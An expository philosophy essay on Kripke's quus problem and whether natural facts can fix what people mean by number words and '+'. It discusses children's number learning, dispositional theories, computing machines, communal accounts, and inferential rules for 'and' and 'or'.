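Psychologists have used the "give me N" task to follow how children come to think about exact numbers. An experimenter puts a pile of toys in front of a child and asks for one, then two, and so on. A child who can recite "one, two, three, four, five" may still hand over a random number of toys when asked for four. Once she can reliably give one toy when asked, but not two, psychologists call her a *one-knower*. She then becomes a two-knower, a three-knower and perhaps a four-knower, but never a five-knower. Usually between three and a half and four, children work out that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted, and from then on they can give any number within their counting range.

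The best-known explanation of this leap is the psychologist Susan Carey's, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She calls the process *bootstrapping*, and says in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011) that it can produce a system of representation more powerful than the one the child started with. Pantsar, following a reconstruction by Beck, describes three stages of the process.

- The child memorises the first few number words in order, as she might memorise a nonsense rhyme. The words have no meaning yet and only hold places in a list.
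- She connects the first words with the objects she can track at once. Her memory holds a model of a single thing, which goes with "one", and a model of a pair, which goes with "two". She applies "two" to any group whose members she can match one-to-one with the model. The same procedure works for "three" and "four", where object tracking gives out.
- She notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the group. She concludes that every word in the list stands for one more than the word before it.

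Carey doubts that the approximate number system helps children get beyond small numbers. For about six months after learning how counting works, children still choose number words at random when estimating the size of larger groups.

Jerry Fodor objected that nobody can learn a system of concepts richer than the one she already has. The philosopher Georges Rey applied this objection to counting, arguing that a child who concludes that each number word means *one greater than* the last must already have the concept of one greater than. Beck replied that the matching procedure does not require this concept. Just as a reasoner can follow a rule of logic without thinking about the rule, a child's mind can match objects to a model without representing that it is matching them. *Refining the role of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026) reports that critics still say an analogy between words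 and groups is no use unless the child already understands how the two correspond.

If Beck is right, the child's procedure embodies "one more" for groups of up to four things, and the question is what determines "one more" for larger groups.

### A number series that loops

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield argued in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006) that nothing in Carey's account does. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word always stands for one more object. Fran's parents then teach her the usual words, but Jan's "diabolic parent" teaches her a list that starts again after "nine".

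| Cookies on the plate | Fran | Jan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none |
| 11 | eleven | one |
| 21 | twenty-one | one |

Jan follows the rule that she and Fran worked out, moving to the next word in her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, and each comes after another, whereas the ordinary series has a first member and never ends. Her arithmetic is also different, since seven cookies and five more make "two".

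This resembles quus, but Rips and colleagues emphasise that Kripke's sceptic compares two fully defined functions, while the twins reach their conclusion before either has heard "ten" or any other word after "nine". For larger groups, "the next word" therefore does not yet pick out anything. Kripke's problem would also remain for Fran after she had learned to count without end, since all her sums would still fit a version of quus.

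They add that three restrictions would rule out loops. No word in the list is followed by the first word, no two words are followed by the same word, and a person could reach every word in the list by counting from the start. But these restrictions amount to the axioms that define the natural numbers, so a child who had grasped them would already have the concept that bootstrapping was supposed to give her.

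Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, replied that the example depends on a loose description of what the first number words mean. Rips and colleagues say that "two" refers to "a property" of collections containing two objects, but any such collection has infinitely many properties, including having two or twelve members. Margolis and Laurence think that "two" simply refers to two, which children learn by hearing the word used for pairs, before they connect it with counting. Each later word then refers to exactly one more than the last, which rules out Jan's system. Insisting that a child's "two" might really mean *two or twelve* would be applying Kripke's scepticism, which extends to every word, including "cat".

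Margolis and Laurence also suggest how the brain could represent exact small numbers. Their proposed module has a node for each number up to four. Each object the visual system tracks sends a signal of strength 1 to the ONE node and 0.5 to the TWO node, and a node needs a total of 1 to become active. A single object activates only ONE. Two objects activate TWO, which sends ONE a signal of −2, switching it off. The nodes get their content from what reliably activates them, as in Fodor's theory. If people have such a module, two objects activate TWO and twelve do not, so the causal facts distinguish two from *two or twelve*. Margolis and Laurence acknowledge that the module is speculative, but they need something like it because the approximate system cannot represent a difference of exactly one.

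Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, answered that children often revise the meanings of words. A child may at first use "shoe" only for shoes that nobody is wearing. They also gave an example in which the small number words keep their meanings. Jan learns the words from "one" to "nineteen", but her parent tells her that the word after "nineteen" is "ten". For Jan, "ten" stands for 10, 20, 30 and so on, while "one" to "nine" mean what they usually do.

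Margolis and Laurence's rule, taken strictly, seems to exclude this example as well. If "ten" refers to 10 and each word refers to exactly one more than the last, the word after "nineteen" has to refer to 20, so it cannot be "ten". Jan can accept the lesson only by letting one word refer to several sizes, or by believing that 19 things and one more make 10. She could disprove that belief with two heaps of buttons, but she could not use buttons to check that adding one *always* gives a new size, including for groups larger than anyone will ever assemble. Rips and colleagues ask why a child would believe this rather than that things run out at some point.

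Real children sometimes believe that the numbers loop back to zero. The paper quotes an interview with a child aged six years and two months who says that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine", after which "you go back to zero". When told that there is a number after that, the child replies, "Well, I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't." No parent had taught the child this system, and it matched ordinary counting for numbers far larger than any group the child had counted.

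Margolis and Laurence also argued that a child's number thoughts could conform to the axioms without her representing them, just as people can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O. This is true in general, but something about the child must make her thoughts conform to those axioms rather than to the rules of a longer loop, and a rule she has learned from "one" to "four" doesn't do so by itself.

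### Simplicity and culture

The looping series may be harder to learn. In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012), Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman describe a computer model of a child learning number words. It searches through many possible systems of meanings, including loops like those Rips and colleagues proposed, and favours shorter definitions that fit the examples it is given. Like real children, the model becomes a one-knower, a two-knower and a three-knower before it learns the general rule. It arrives at the ordinary series, though it can also learn a looping one if the examples support it.

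The model gives a definite answer to the charge that bootstrapping cannot work. As a theory of content, however, it relies on a distinction between simple and contrived definitions, as Millikan's argument did, because a looping number system could have the shorter definition in a different basic vocabulary. The naturalist must also explain why the simpler definition is what a child means and not just what she is likely to guess.

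Pantsar raises another rival, which he considers more serious than loops because it fits a known human ability. The approximate system compresses large numbers, so the step from 8 to 9 seems smaller than that from 2 to 3. Number words might have followed this pattern, with one word for four things, another for five or six, and the next for seven, eight or nine. In some experiments, members of Amazonian peoples with few number words, such as the Mundurukú, spaced numbers on a line in roughly this compressed way. The evidence is mixed, since in one such study people used only the two ends of the line in 37 per cent of runs.

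Pantsar thinks both systems contribute. Object tracking gives children the idea of separate, exact units, and the approximate system gives them experience of larger groups and the idea that quantities keep increasing. He thinks this last idea would also prevent loops. It should certainly prevent Jan's, since eleven cookies look like many more than one. It is less clear that it would prevent a loop that starts after a million and ninety-nine, because people have little idea what such large quantities look like.

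On his account, the rest comes from culture. Children learn linear number systems because the people around them use them, and those systems may have begun with tallies in which each stroke stood for one thing. This plausibly explains why English-speaking children end up with "five" and "six" instead of one word for both. It explains less about the whole series of numbers. If a child means the endless series because her teachers do, a naturalist still has to explain what makes the teachers mean it.

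### Addition and infinite sets

The causal route therefore works best for exact numbers up to about four. In that range, people can track each object, and a brain state could respond to pairs and not to other groups. The route also covers a few sums of small numbers, such as 1 + 2 = 3.

If bootstrapping succeeded, it would help with larger sums by explaining how the symbol for the next number gets its content, which the evolutionary theories left open. A child could then work out 68 + 57 by starting at 68 and counting on 57 places. But if "next number" is defined only as far as the child's list goes, the result would again be bounded addition.

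Perception offers even less help with infinite sets, because the set of all even numbers has no location, unlike the eggs in Steve's carton. Rips and colleagues point out that there may be only finitely many physical objects, in which case there would be no groups for the larger number words to stand for. Mathematicians who define numbers as sets deal with this by adopting an axiom that an infinite set exists, which they did not derive from perception.

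## Dispositions, machines and communities as fixers of addition

A child has learned only finitely many number words and done only finitely many sums, but she would also answer some sums she has never done if asked. A *disposition* is what a person or thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise, so a wine glass that nobody ever drops is still disposed to break. Someone who has never met "68 + 57" may likewise be disposed to answer "125". On a dispositional theory of content, such dispositions make her mean addition by "+". In the version that Kripke examined, a person means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numerals "m" and "n", she would reply with the numeral for their sum if asked for "m + n".

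The dispositional theory relies only on natural facts, and it rules out quus as Kripke first defined it. On this theory, anyone who meant quus would be disposed to answer "5" to "68 + 57", and hardly anyone is.

### Kripke's three objections

People's dispositions to add are limited too, because some numbers are so long that a person would, as Kripke put it, "die of old age before the questioner completes his question". The sceptic therefore only has to choose a function that differs from addition for numbers too large for a person to reach. Boghossian's *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015) calls such numbers *inaccessible*, and calls a function *quus-like* if it matches addition up to some inaccessible number and differs after that. Notation such as 10¹⁰⁰ gives people short names for very large numbers, but there is still a largest number that anyone could compute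 with. People also have to define this notation using words whose meaning the theorist must already have explained.

Simon Blackburn replied that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions. A glass, for example, would break if struck at any of infinitely many places and angles. Boghossian agrees about the glass but thinks a person is different. A harder blow would break the glass as it is, but if a person as she is were asked to add two inaccessible numbers, she would die before taking in the question.

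C. B. Martin and John Heil defended the theory by denying that dispositions always match statements about what would happen. A well-packed fragile glass is still fragile, even though it would not break if dropped. Perhaps a short life hides a person's disposition to add inaccessible numbers in the same way. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird answered, and Boghossian agrees, that the packing is outside the glass, whereas the limits on a person's memory and lifespan belong to her.

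Kripke's objection from error is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a woman regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and answers "115". If all her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means a function whose value for 68 and 57 is 115, and her answer is correct.

He also objected that a disposition concerns what a person would do, whereas meaning concerns what she should do. If she means addition, she should answer "125", whatever she is likely to say. Boghossian sets this objection aside because he doubts that meaning creates obligations in any strict sense. He also points out that a utilitarian can identify the goodness of an act with its tendency to promote happiness without claiming that the word "good" means this. A dispositionalist could similarly distinguish the property of meaning plus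 from our concept of it.

He replaces it with an objection about explanation. Suppose someone looks at "68 + 57", is ready to say "125", and keeps quiet. Her meaning plus helps explain why she is ready to say it. Nothing explains itself, so meaning plus cannot be the same thing as that readiness. A dispositionalist might answer that a general disposition to give sums explains this particular one. But a general disposition that consisted only of the particular ones would not explain any of them, so the answer needs something that underlies them all, such as a method of adding.

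The objections from error and explanation count against identifying meaning with dispositions, but not against a weaker view, known as *supervenience*, on which two people with exactly the same dispositions must mean the same thing. Boghossian therefore gives most weight to the objection from finiteness. If a person who meant plus and a person who meant a quus-like function could have the same dispositions, the weaker view is false too.

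### Ideal conditions

Dispositionalists often reply that meaning depends on what a person would say in ideal conditions. To rule out errors, these might include being sober, well rested and in a quiet room. Kripke answered that some people forget to carry even then. Boghossian adds that conditions that suit one creature need not suit another. Jabba the Hutt, the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, might do arithmetic best in a noisy room with harsh lights and no sleep. He and a human could both mean addition, so meaning addition cannot be the same as giving sums in a quiet room.

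Because people's brains and lives are finite, the theorist has to idealise much further, and imagine that the person has a larger brain and lives as long as the sum requires. Kripke complains that nobody can tell what she would then do, since she might go insane or follow a quus-like rule. As Boghossian points out, this shows only that we do not know whether the theory is true. Boghossian's own objection is that a person's dispositions are the ones she has now, not the ones she would have with a larger brain and a longer life. Similarly, a tortoise cannot overtake a hare, even if a much bigger and faster tortoise could.

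People still tend to feel sure that the enlarged person would give sums. Kripke explains that they imagine her carrying out her present intention with better equipment. If she intends to add, she will give sums, but if she intends to follow a quus-like rule, the equipment will help her follow that rule instead. Their confidence comes from assuming that she means plus, which is what the theorist set out to explain.

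Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, considers two attempts to describe the ideal conditions without this assumption. The first gives the person a long enough life and a bigger brain. He grants that she would then add correctly, but the bigger brain means that these are not her own dispositions. The second gives her a long enough life and a lifelong supply of paper and pencils. These may be her own dispositions, but some people would keep making the same mistakes however much paper they had. A theorist who chooses other conditions because people answer with the sum under them has used the fact that "+" means addition to choose the facts that were supposed to explain it.

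### Adding by columns

A better reply starts from how people add. To work out 68 + 57 by columns, a person adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. She then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. No digits remain, so she writes the carried 1 and gets 125. Each column requires the same skill of adding two digits and a carry. Each digit can take ten values and the carry is either 0 or 1, so someone who can handle these 200 cases can handle any column of any sum of two numbers.

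Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) uses this fact to answer the finiteness objection. As Guardo explains the argument, people have *simple* dispositions to answer easy sums at once, and *complex* dispositions to answer harder ones by going through steps, as when someone works out that 1,091 + 2,906 is 3,997. For sums that are too long for a lifetime, Warren introduces *composite* dispositions. Imagine someone who adds so slowly that she would be dead by the fourteenth column of this sum:

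714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825

Someone who would fail to complete a fifteen-column addition correctly can still do any one of its columns. Warren counts her as having a composite disposition to give the correct answer if each step would lead to the next and the last would complete that answer. Guardo finds this reply promising. Its advantage over idealisation is that she already has all the component dispositions, with her actual brain and lifespan.

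The difficulty is in the link between the columns. The method consists of the 200 cases and an instruction to repeat until no digits remain. A rival method could use the same 200 cases but repeat until no digits remain or until a trillion columns are finished, and in the second case rub everything out and write 5. Someone who added a column every second, without sleeping, would finish about 2.5 billion columns in 80 years, so nobody working alone would ever act differently on the two methods.

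A defender of Warren can say that "repeat until no digits remain" is itself a small disposition. After each column, however many she has finished, the person looks one place to the left, adds if there are digits there, and stops if there are none. If someone gave her a worksheet with a trillion columns already filled in, she would continue from there in the usual way. The trillion-column method would require her to keep count, which she does not do. This seems a good reason to reject that method, and a better one than past answers or past usefulness could provide.

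The sceptic can still choose a threshold too long for any possible worksheet, which makes the worksheet test impossible. The defender can say only that the columns in such a sum would be like the others. Shorter sums are also a problem, because a person who adds for long enough eventually falls asleep or dies, and a full list of her dispositions includes stopping at that point. To exclude this, the defender has to treat sleep and death as interruptions to her method rather than parts of it.

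Martin and Heil distinguish a person's mastery of addition, which is ready for numbers of any size, from her capacity to take in large numbers, which is limited. Boghossian illustrates the idea with a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape for the symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a table of rules. The table alone determines which function the machine computes. If one part of the brain held the rules for addition and another part held the numbers, a person might be following the rule for addition even though some numbers are too long for her. But Boghossian objects that it is just as hard to say which rule a part of the brain is following as to say which function a person means. That part of the brain will also work for only a limited time before it breaks down.

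### Which dispositions count

Warren deals with mistakes by counting only some of a person's answers. According to Guardo, they must be answers she gives in *normal* conditions, when nothing inside or outside her interferes with her thinking. They must also be *general*, meaning that she gives them in the overwhelming majority of such situations, and *stable*, meaning that she tends to reach them again when she checks. If someone forgets to carry in the seventeenth column of a sum, she has made a mistake rather than correctly computed some odd function, because in normal conditions she has a general and stable disposition to carry there.

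Guardo objects that nothing justifies the choice of these dispositions over others. A person who would answer "125" when sober may also have a disposition to answer "5" when drunk. She has both dispositions now, just as someone can be disposed to grant a favour if asked politely and to refuse if asked rudely. Calling the sober answer correct does not help, because "125" is correct only if "+" means plus. In Guardo's view, Warren has shown at most that if normal, general and stable dispositions fix meaning, then "+" means addition. Neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge with facts about the neocortex can support the claim with evidence from brain scans and from patients with damage there. Guardo thinks that dispositionalists need a comparable reason for their claim, and he doubts that they have one.

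Warren might reply that his conditions give most words the meanings people think they have, and that this fit supports the conditions, as it does for other theories. This is a fair reply about ordinary mistakes. But a quus-like function fits the same answers as addition, so in arithmetic the support is only as good as the appeal to composite dispositions.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, reports that Warren explains normal conditions partly by the circumstances in which people's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Oxygen, for example, affects how people think but does not count as interference, because people evolved in it. This account excludes drunkenness from normal conditions more naturally than it excludes limited memory, since humans have always had limited memories.

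Stability also fails to exclude some rivals to addition. Warren requires only that the proportion of deviant answers approach zero as the number of attempts increases. Berg imagines a person who works out the same sum repeatedly, and a rule that requires her to quadd on prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and add on the rest. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but only 168 of the first 1,000, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. Someone who answers "125" every time therefore satisfies Warren's condition for this rule as well as for addition.

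Berg also has a more general objection. Warren admits that people may make some mistakes even in normal conditions, but if their dispositions in those conditions determine what they mean, it is hard to see what makes an answer mistaken. Warren can say that an occasional slip is a mistake because it differs from the person's usual answer, but this does not help with someone who is consistently wrong. Berg's example is someone who cannot tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms". Warren's theory implies that she means *elm or beech* by the word, even if she knows that elms and beeches are different trees and that the word names only one of them.

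### Boghossian's conclusion

Boghossian argues that if natural facts alone determine what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. This claim is weaker than the sceptic's because it does not imply that nobody means anything. Someone who is certain that "+" determinately means addition can conclude that something besides natural facts determines meaning.

Some philosophers, including Paul Horwich, think that this asks too much of the naturalist. Explanations end somewhere, and it may simply be true that certain dispositions go with meaning plus. Boghossian agrees that explanations end, but finds some claims of this sort implausible in themselves. He borrows Stephen Schiffer's example of a photographer who tells someone to stand "over there". It is hard to believe that she referred to an area with an edge exact to the millimetre when nothing in her mind or surroundings determines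 that edge. Boghossian finds it equally hard to believe that dispositions determine that someone means plus when they fit a quus-like function equally well.

Such a view would also make it impossible for any human being to mean a quus-like function by a symbol she had not defined. If everyone whose answers fit addition, as far as those answers go, means addition, then someone who meant a quus-like function would have to give some answers that do not fit addition. She could do this only with numbers within her reach, where the quus-like function has the same values as addition, so she would have to break the rule she supposedly meant. Boghossian thinks that someone who accepts this result should explain what makes plus so special. Philosophers who regard addition as a more natural function than its rivals believe they have an explanation.

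He considers other natural facts too. People are disposed to check and correct their sums, but these dispositions have the same limits as the others. Causes do little to explain how a thought can be about something abstract, such as addition. The remaining candidate is the inner workings of the brain, which might determine a function as the workings of a calculator seem to.

### Machines that break down

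Kripke imagined someone who answers the sceptic by building a machine that embodies the function she means. Like her, the machine is finite, so it can accept only so many numbers before its parts wear out. Its wires can also melt and its gears slip, and it may then print something other than the sum. Kripke argued that nothing in the machine itself determines whether this is a malfunction. It is one if the designer meant the machine to add, but if the designer had planned on the gear slipping, the same machine would be working perfectly.

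Edward Stabler tested the argument on something simpler than an adding machine, a wire from an input to an output. If the number of voltage pulses at each end stands for a number, then 12 pulses in give 12 pulses out, and the wire computes the function that returns whatever number it receives. Real wires eventually fail, so suppose this one fails after the 57th pulse. Why not say instead that it computed a function that returns numbers up to 57 unchanged and gives 0 for anything larger?

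Stabler answers, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that we can use the physics of simple circuits to work out what the wire would have done if it had gone on conducting normally. It would have passed on the 58th pulse as well. The function a system computes is then the one it would compute if it lasted long enough in normal conditions. Boghossian replies that the phrase "in normal conditions" makes the account depend on a designer again. Someone could count it as normal for the wire to conduct 57 pulses and then stop, in which case it would malfunction if it went on conducting.

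A household fuse makes this suggestion less strange, since it is a strip of metal that does its job by melting. Physics can explain why the metal conducts and why it melts, but it does not classify either as success or failure. An electrician can, because she knows what fuses are for. Stabler is right that people rarely have trouble seeing which conditions someone had in mind for a device. But this is knowledge of the maker's intentions, which already have content, and content is what a naturalistic theory has to explain.

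Machines can therefore mean addition only in the sense that their makers do. Brains have no such maker, and Boghossian doubts that natural selection can play that role, for much the same reason that Millikan's theory had trouble with bounded addition. The philosopher Jeff Buechner has extended Kripke's argument to computers in general. He thinks that if the argument is sound, it threatens the standard definition of a computer as a physical machine that carries out physical computations, because no physical fact would settle which computation a machine was carrying out.

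### Labels, numerals and numbers

Even if a device never breaks down and every possible input has been tried, there can still be doubt about what it computes. For example, an electronic gate with two inputs might output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. The last two columns show what it computes if engineers let high voltage stand for 1 and if they let it stand for 0.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | High stands for 1 | High stands for 0 |
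|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the gate computes "and" on the first labelling, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. It computes "or" on the other labelling, because the output is then 1 unless both inputs are 0.

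Even if high voltage is the obvious choice for 1, the function a gate computes can still depend on where we draw the line between 0 and 1. The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a gate that responds to low, middle and high voltages. It gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a middle output in every other case. If only high voltages count as 1, the gate computes "and". If middle voltages count as 1 as well, it computes "or".

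The same thing happens with addition. An eight-bit adder is a circuit that adds eight-digit binary numbers. It uses the column method, and a wire brings a carry into the first column, normally at low voltage to show that there is nothing to carry. If low voltage instead stands for 1 and high voltage for 0 throughout, the circuit still adds each column correctly, because the rules for adding a binary column with a carry stay the same when 0 and 1 change places. But the low voltage on the first wire now stands for a carried 1, so for every pair of numbers the circuit gives one more than the sum (as long as this fits into eight digits). For 68 and 57, it gives 126.

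These cases depend on the difference between computing on numerals and computing on numbers. A machine turns some strings of marks or voltages into others, whatever the strings stand for. When someone enters "10111" and "1" and the machine prints "11000", it has added if the numerals are binary, but not if they are decimal. Even Stabler's wire computes a function on numbers only because he lets a row of pulses stand for the number of pulses in it.

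People use numerals for more than written sums. Someone who writes "68" for one flock of sheep and "57" for another can count the sheep when the flocks join, and her count would conflict with any interpretation of her numerals that makes her sums always one too high. So a person's whole practice rules out labellings that a circuit on its own does not. But it rules them out only for numbers she can count up to, and "count" is open to the same kind of reinterpretation as "+".

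The philosopher Frances Egan has a more positive view of computation. Vision scientists describe certain cells in the eye as computing a mathematical function of the light that falls on them. Egan regards this function as a kind of content, often called *function-theoretic content*. The states of the cells represent the inputs and outputs of the function. The cells would compute the same function in the auditory system, where they would have nothing to do with light. When scientists go on to say that the cells represent edges or surfaces, Egan takes this to be a gloss that links the mathematics to the ability the scientists want to explain.

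If she is right, mathematical content is in one way the easiest kind to have. An adder's states represent numbers because a mapping links them with numbers and the machine's operation matches addition under that mapping. Nothing has to pass from the number 68 to the machine, so it does not matter that numbers have no effects. But the eight-bit circuit has one mapping that makes it an adder and another that makes it something else. A scientist can choose the mapping that gives the most useful explanation, but a naturalist cannot use that choice to explain the scientist's own thoughts about addition, because the scientist makes it by thinking about addition.

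### Kripke's communal answer

Kripke offered an answer on Wittgenstein's behalf and compared it with David Hume's treatment of causation. He accepted that no fact about a person makes her mean addition, and described instead when people may say that she means it. A teacher says that a pupil means addition by "+" when the pupil's answers agree with hers often enough and any mistakes look like slips in the usual method. If the pupil goes on insisting that "68 + 57" is 5, the teacher says that he has not understood.

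Saying that people mean addition is useful because they depend on one another's answers. When a customer buys two books for $68 and $57, she and the cashier both expect the total to be $125. On Kripke's account, it makes sense to say that either of them means addition because each belongs to a community whose members can compare their answers, and we cannot say this of a person considered in isolation.

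A naturalist might prefer to turn this into a theory of what makes answers correct. On that theory, the correct answer to a sum is by definition the one that nearly everyone in the community would give. Kripke denied holding this view. He said it would be a dispositional theory for communities, open to some of the same objections as the theory for individuals.

A community account does allow for one person's mistakes. As Berg notes, it at least provides a clear standard, because the woman who answers "115" disagrees with everybody else. But it provides no standard for the community itself. If nearly everyone would drop the carry in some very long sum, then on this account dropping it would be correct.

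A community doesn't escape the finiteness objection either. Suppose clerks work on one sum in relay, each taking over at the column where the last one died. At a column a second, they would finish about 300 billion columns in ten thousand years, far more than one person could. But some numbers would still be too long for them, and a quus-like function could differ from addition only for those numbers. Boghossian adds that philosophers usually appeal to the community to explain how an ordinary speaker can borrow a word's meaning from experts. The experts can't add inaccessible numbers, so the ordinary speaker has nothing to borrow.

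Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the problem would remain even if a community had answered every possible sum. He defines a function, *grus*, that matched addition until now but always gives 5 from now on. All the answers people have given so far fit grus as well as they fit addition, including any already given to "68 + 57". He concludes that since these answers do not distinguish the two functions, the dispositions that produced them cannot either.

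The argument works well against a theory based on past answers. It seems less convincing against one based on dispositions, because people who would say "125" whenever asked would also say it tomorrow, whereas someone who meant grus should then say "5". Guardo replies that our dispositions do not refer to particular times. If they did, the theorist would have to explain how a disposition comes to be about next Tuesday and not some other day, which is again a question about content. But sugar will be soluble next Tuesday without representing the date, so it isn't clear that a disposition to answer "125" then has to represent it either.

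Kripke's own communal answer avoids the finiteness objection. A teacher can properly say that a pupil means addition after a finite number of answers, and she does not claim that some fact about him settles every sum. But a naturalist who adopts this answer has to give up the kind of determinate content that Kripke's sceptic asked for. If two people agree about every sum that anyone could check, others may say that both mean addition, and there is no further fact about whether one of them really means a quus-like function.

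## Rules of inference and the meaning of "and", "or" and "every"

Quus-like functions cause trouble because addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and nobody can work through them all. But "and" joins two statements, each either true or false, so the operation it stands for has only four cases. If dispositions can settle the meaning of any abstract word at all, they should be able to settle the meaning of "and".

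*Inferentialism* is the view that a word gets its meaning from the way people reason with it. Some inferentialists identify the meaning of "and" with its inferential role. Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, defend a moderate version, on which the meaning of "and" is its contribution to the truth or falsity of sentences, and the inferences people are disposed to make determine that contribution. The moderate version suits a naturalist who wants to know how a word comes to stand for an operation.

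### From rules to truth tables

Logicians divide the basic rules for a logical word into introduction rules, which lead to a conclusion containing the word, and elimination rules, which lead from a premise containing it. For "and" they are:

- Introduction: from A and B together, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A. From "A and B", infer B.

Christopher Peacocke, who raised the problem of reduced content, used such rules in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). As Ludwig explains in a review, Peacocke analyses each concept by its *possession condition*, a statement of what it takes to have the concept. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find inferences of these forms compelling because of their form, without needing a further reason.

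This condition concerns only the thinker, so Peacocke connects her with an operation by adding that "and" stands for whichever operation makes these inferences always lead from truths to truths. If A and B are both true, "A and B" must be true, because the introduction rule leads from them to it. If at least one is false, "A and B" must be false, because otherwise an elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. This covers all four combinations of truth values without requiring the operation to have any effect on anyone.

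### Tonk

The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show that rules of inference do not always give a word a meaning. Its introduction rule lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and its elimination rule lets us infer B from "A tonk B". Someone who accepted both rules could start from "Cleveland is in Ohio", infer "Cleveland is in Ohio tonk 68 + 57 = 5", and conclude that 68 + 57 = 5.

No operation makes both rules for "tonk" truth-preserving, because when A is true and B is false, the introduction rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. Peacocke can therefore deny that "tonk" expresses a concept.

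In Boghossian and Williamson's symposium *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian objects that Peacocke's requirement excludes too much. People who use the slur "Boche" infer from someone's being German that he is a Boche, and from his being a Boche that he is cruel. These rules lead from truths to falsehoods, but Boghossian finds it hard to believe that racists who use such words fail to express complete thoughts. He agrees that nobody has a concept of tonk, but his reason is that someone prepared to infer anything from everything would no longer be recognisably inferring.

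Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in 1962 by requiring new rules to be *conservative*. Adding rules for a new word must not make a conclusion derivable from premises it couldn't be derived from before, unless the word appears in the premises or the conclusion. The rules for "and" meet this requirement, because elimination only gives back the A and B that introduction started from, but the rules for "tonk" do not.

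Whether a word meets Belnap's requirement depends on the inferences people already accept. Romero Rodríguez reports that Belnap noticed the rules for "tonk" could be harmless in some other settings. Prior's argument chains two inferences together, so people who did not allow chaining could use "tonk" without being able to prove everything. A naturalist can accept Belnap's requirement, since it concerns which statements people can derive from which others and does not mention meaning.

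In *Talking with Tonkers* (2015), Jared Warren disputes the usual verdict, arguing that any rules can give a word a meaning and that the rules that do so are automatically valid. If he is right, people who added "tonk" to an ordinary language and kept all their old rules would presumably end up with a language in which every sentence was true, so their other words could hardly mean what they used to.

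### Carnap's problem

The rules for "or" raise a difficulty that the rules for "and" do not. The introduction rules lead from A to "A or B", and also from B, so "A or B" must be true whenever at least one part is true. The elimination rule is reasoning by cases: if C follows from A and also from B, then C follows from "A or B". But these rules may not ensure that "A or B" is false when A and B are both false, as its ordinary meaning requires.

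The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had written in 1937 that people may choose any rules of inference they like, and that the choice will determine what the logical symbols mean. By 1943, according to *Carnap on Quantum Mechanics* (2023), he had discovered that the rules of classical logic do not. (Classical logic is the standard kind, in which "p or not-p" is provable for every p.)

A *valuation* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence of a language. On one valuation, a sentence is true exactly when it can be proved using classical logic alone.

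| Sentence | Provable by logic alone? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | no | false |
| It is not raining | no | false |
| It is raining or it is not raining | yes | true |
| It is raining or it is snowing | no | false |

This valuation respects every classical inference. If the premises of an inference are true on it, each has a proof, and adding the inference to the end of those proofs gives a proof of the conclusion, so the conclusion is true as well. But "or" no longer stands for an operation on truth values. "It is snowing" is also false, so the last two sentences each join two false sentences with "or", yet one is true and the other false. "Not" has also changed, because a sentence and its negation can both be false.

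A small change to the valuation meets the objection that "It is raining" is true on a rainy day whatever anyone can prove, and that causal facts about the word "raining" ensure this. A sentence is simple if it contains no logical words. The new valuation counts a sentence as true if it follows by logic from the true simple sentences, and as false otherwise. Every simple sentence then has the right value. On a dry day, "It is raining" is false, but "It is not raining" is also false, because it doesn't follow from any collection of simple sentences. However, "It is raining or it is not raining" is still true.

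Another deviant valuation makes every sentence true, so under it no inference leads from a truth to a falsehood. The inferences a person accepts therefore fit meanings that no truth table describes, and a naturalist who relies on those inferences cannot yet explain why the person means *or* by "or".

### Rejection and several conclusions

*A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014) describes two additions to the rules that Carnap proposed. Rules of refutation exclude valuations on which a sentence and its negation are both true, and rules with several alternative conclusions exclude valuations on which neither is true.

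Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt later developed systems with rules for rejecting sentences as well as for accepting them. In these systems, someone who rejects A and rejects B should also reject "A or B". Suppose it is correct to reject exactly the sentences that are false. On the dry-day valuation, "It is raining" and "It is not raining" are both false, so it is correct to reject each. By the rule, it should then be correct to reject "It is raining or it is not raining". But that sentence is true on the valuation, so the valuation is incompatible with the rule.

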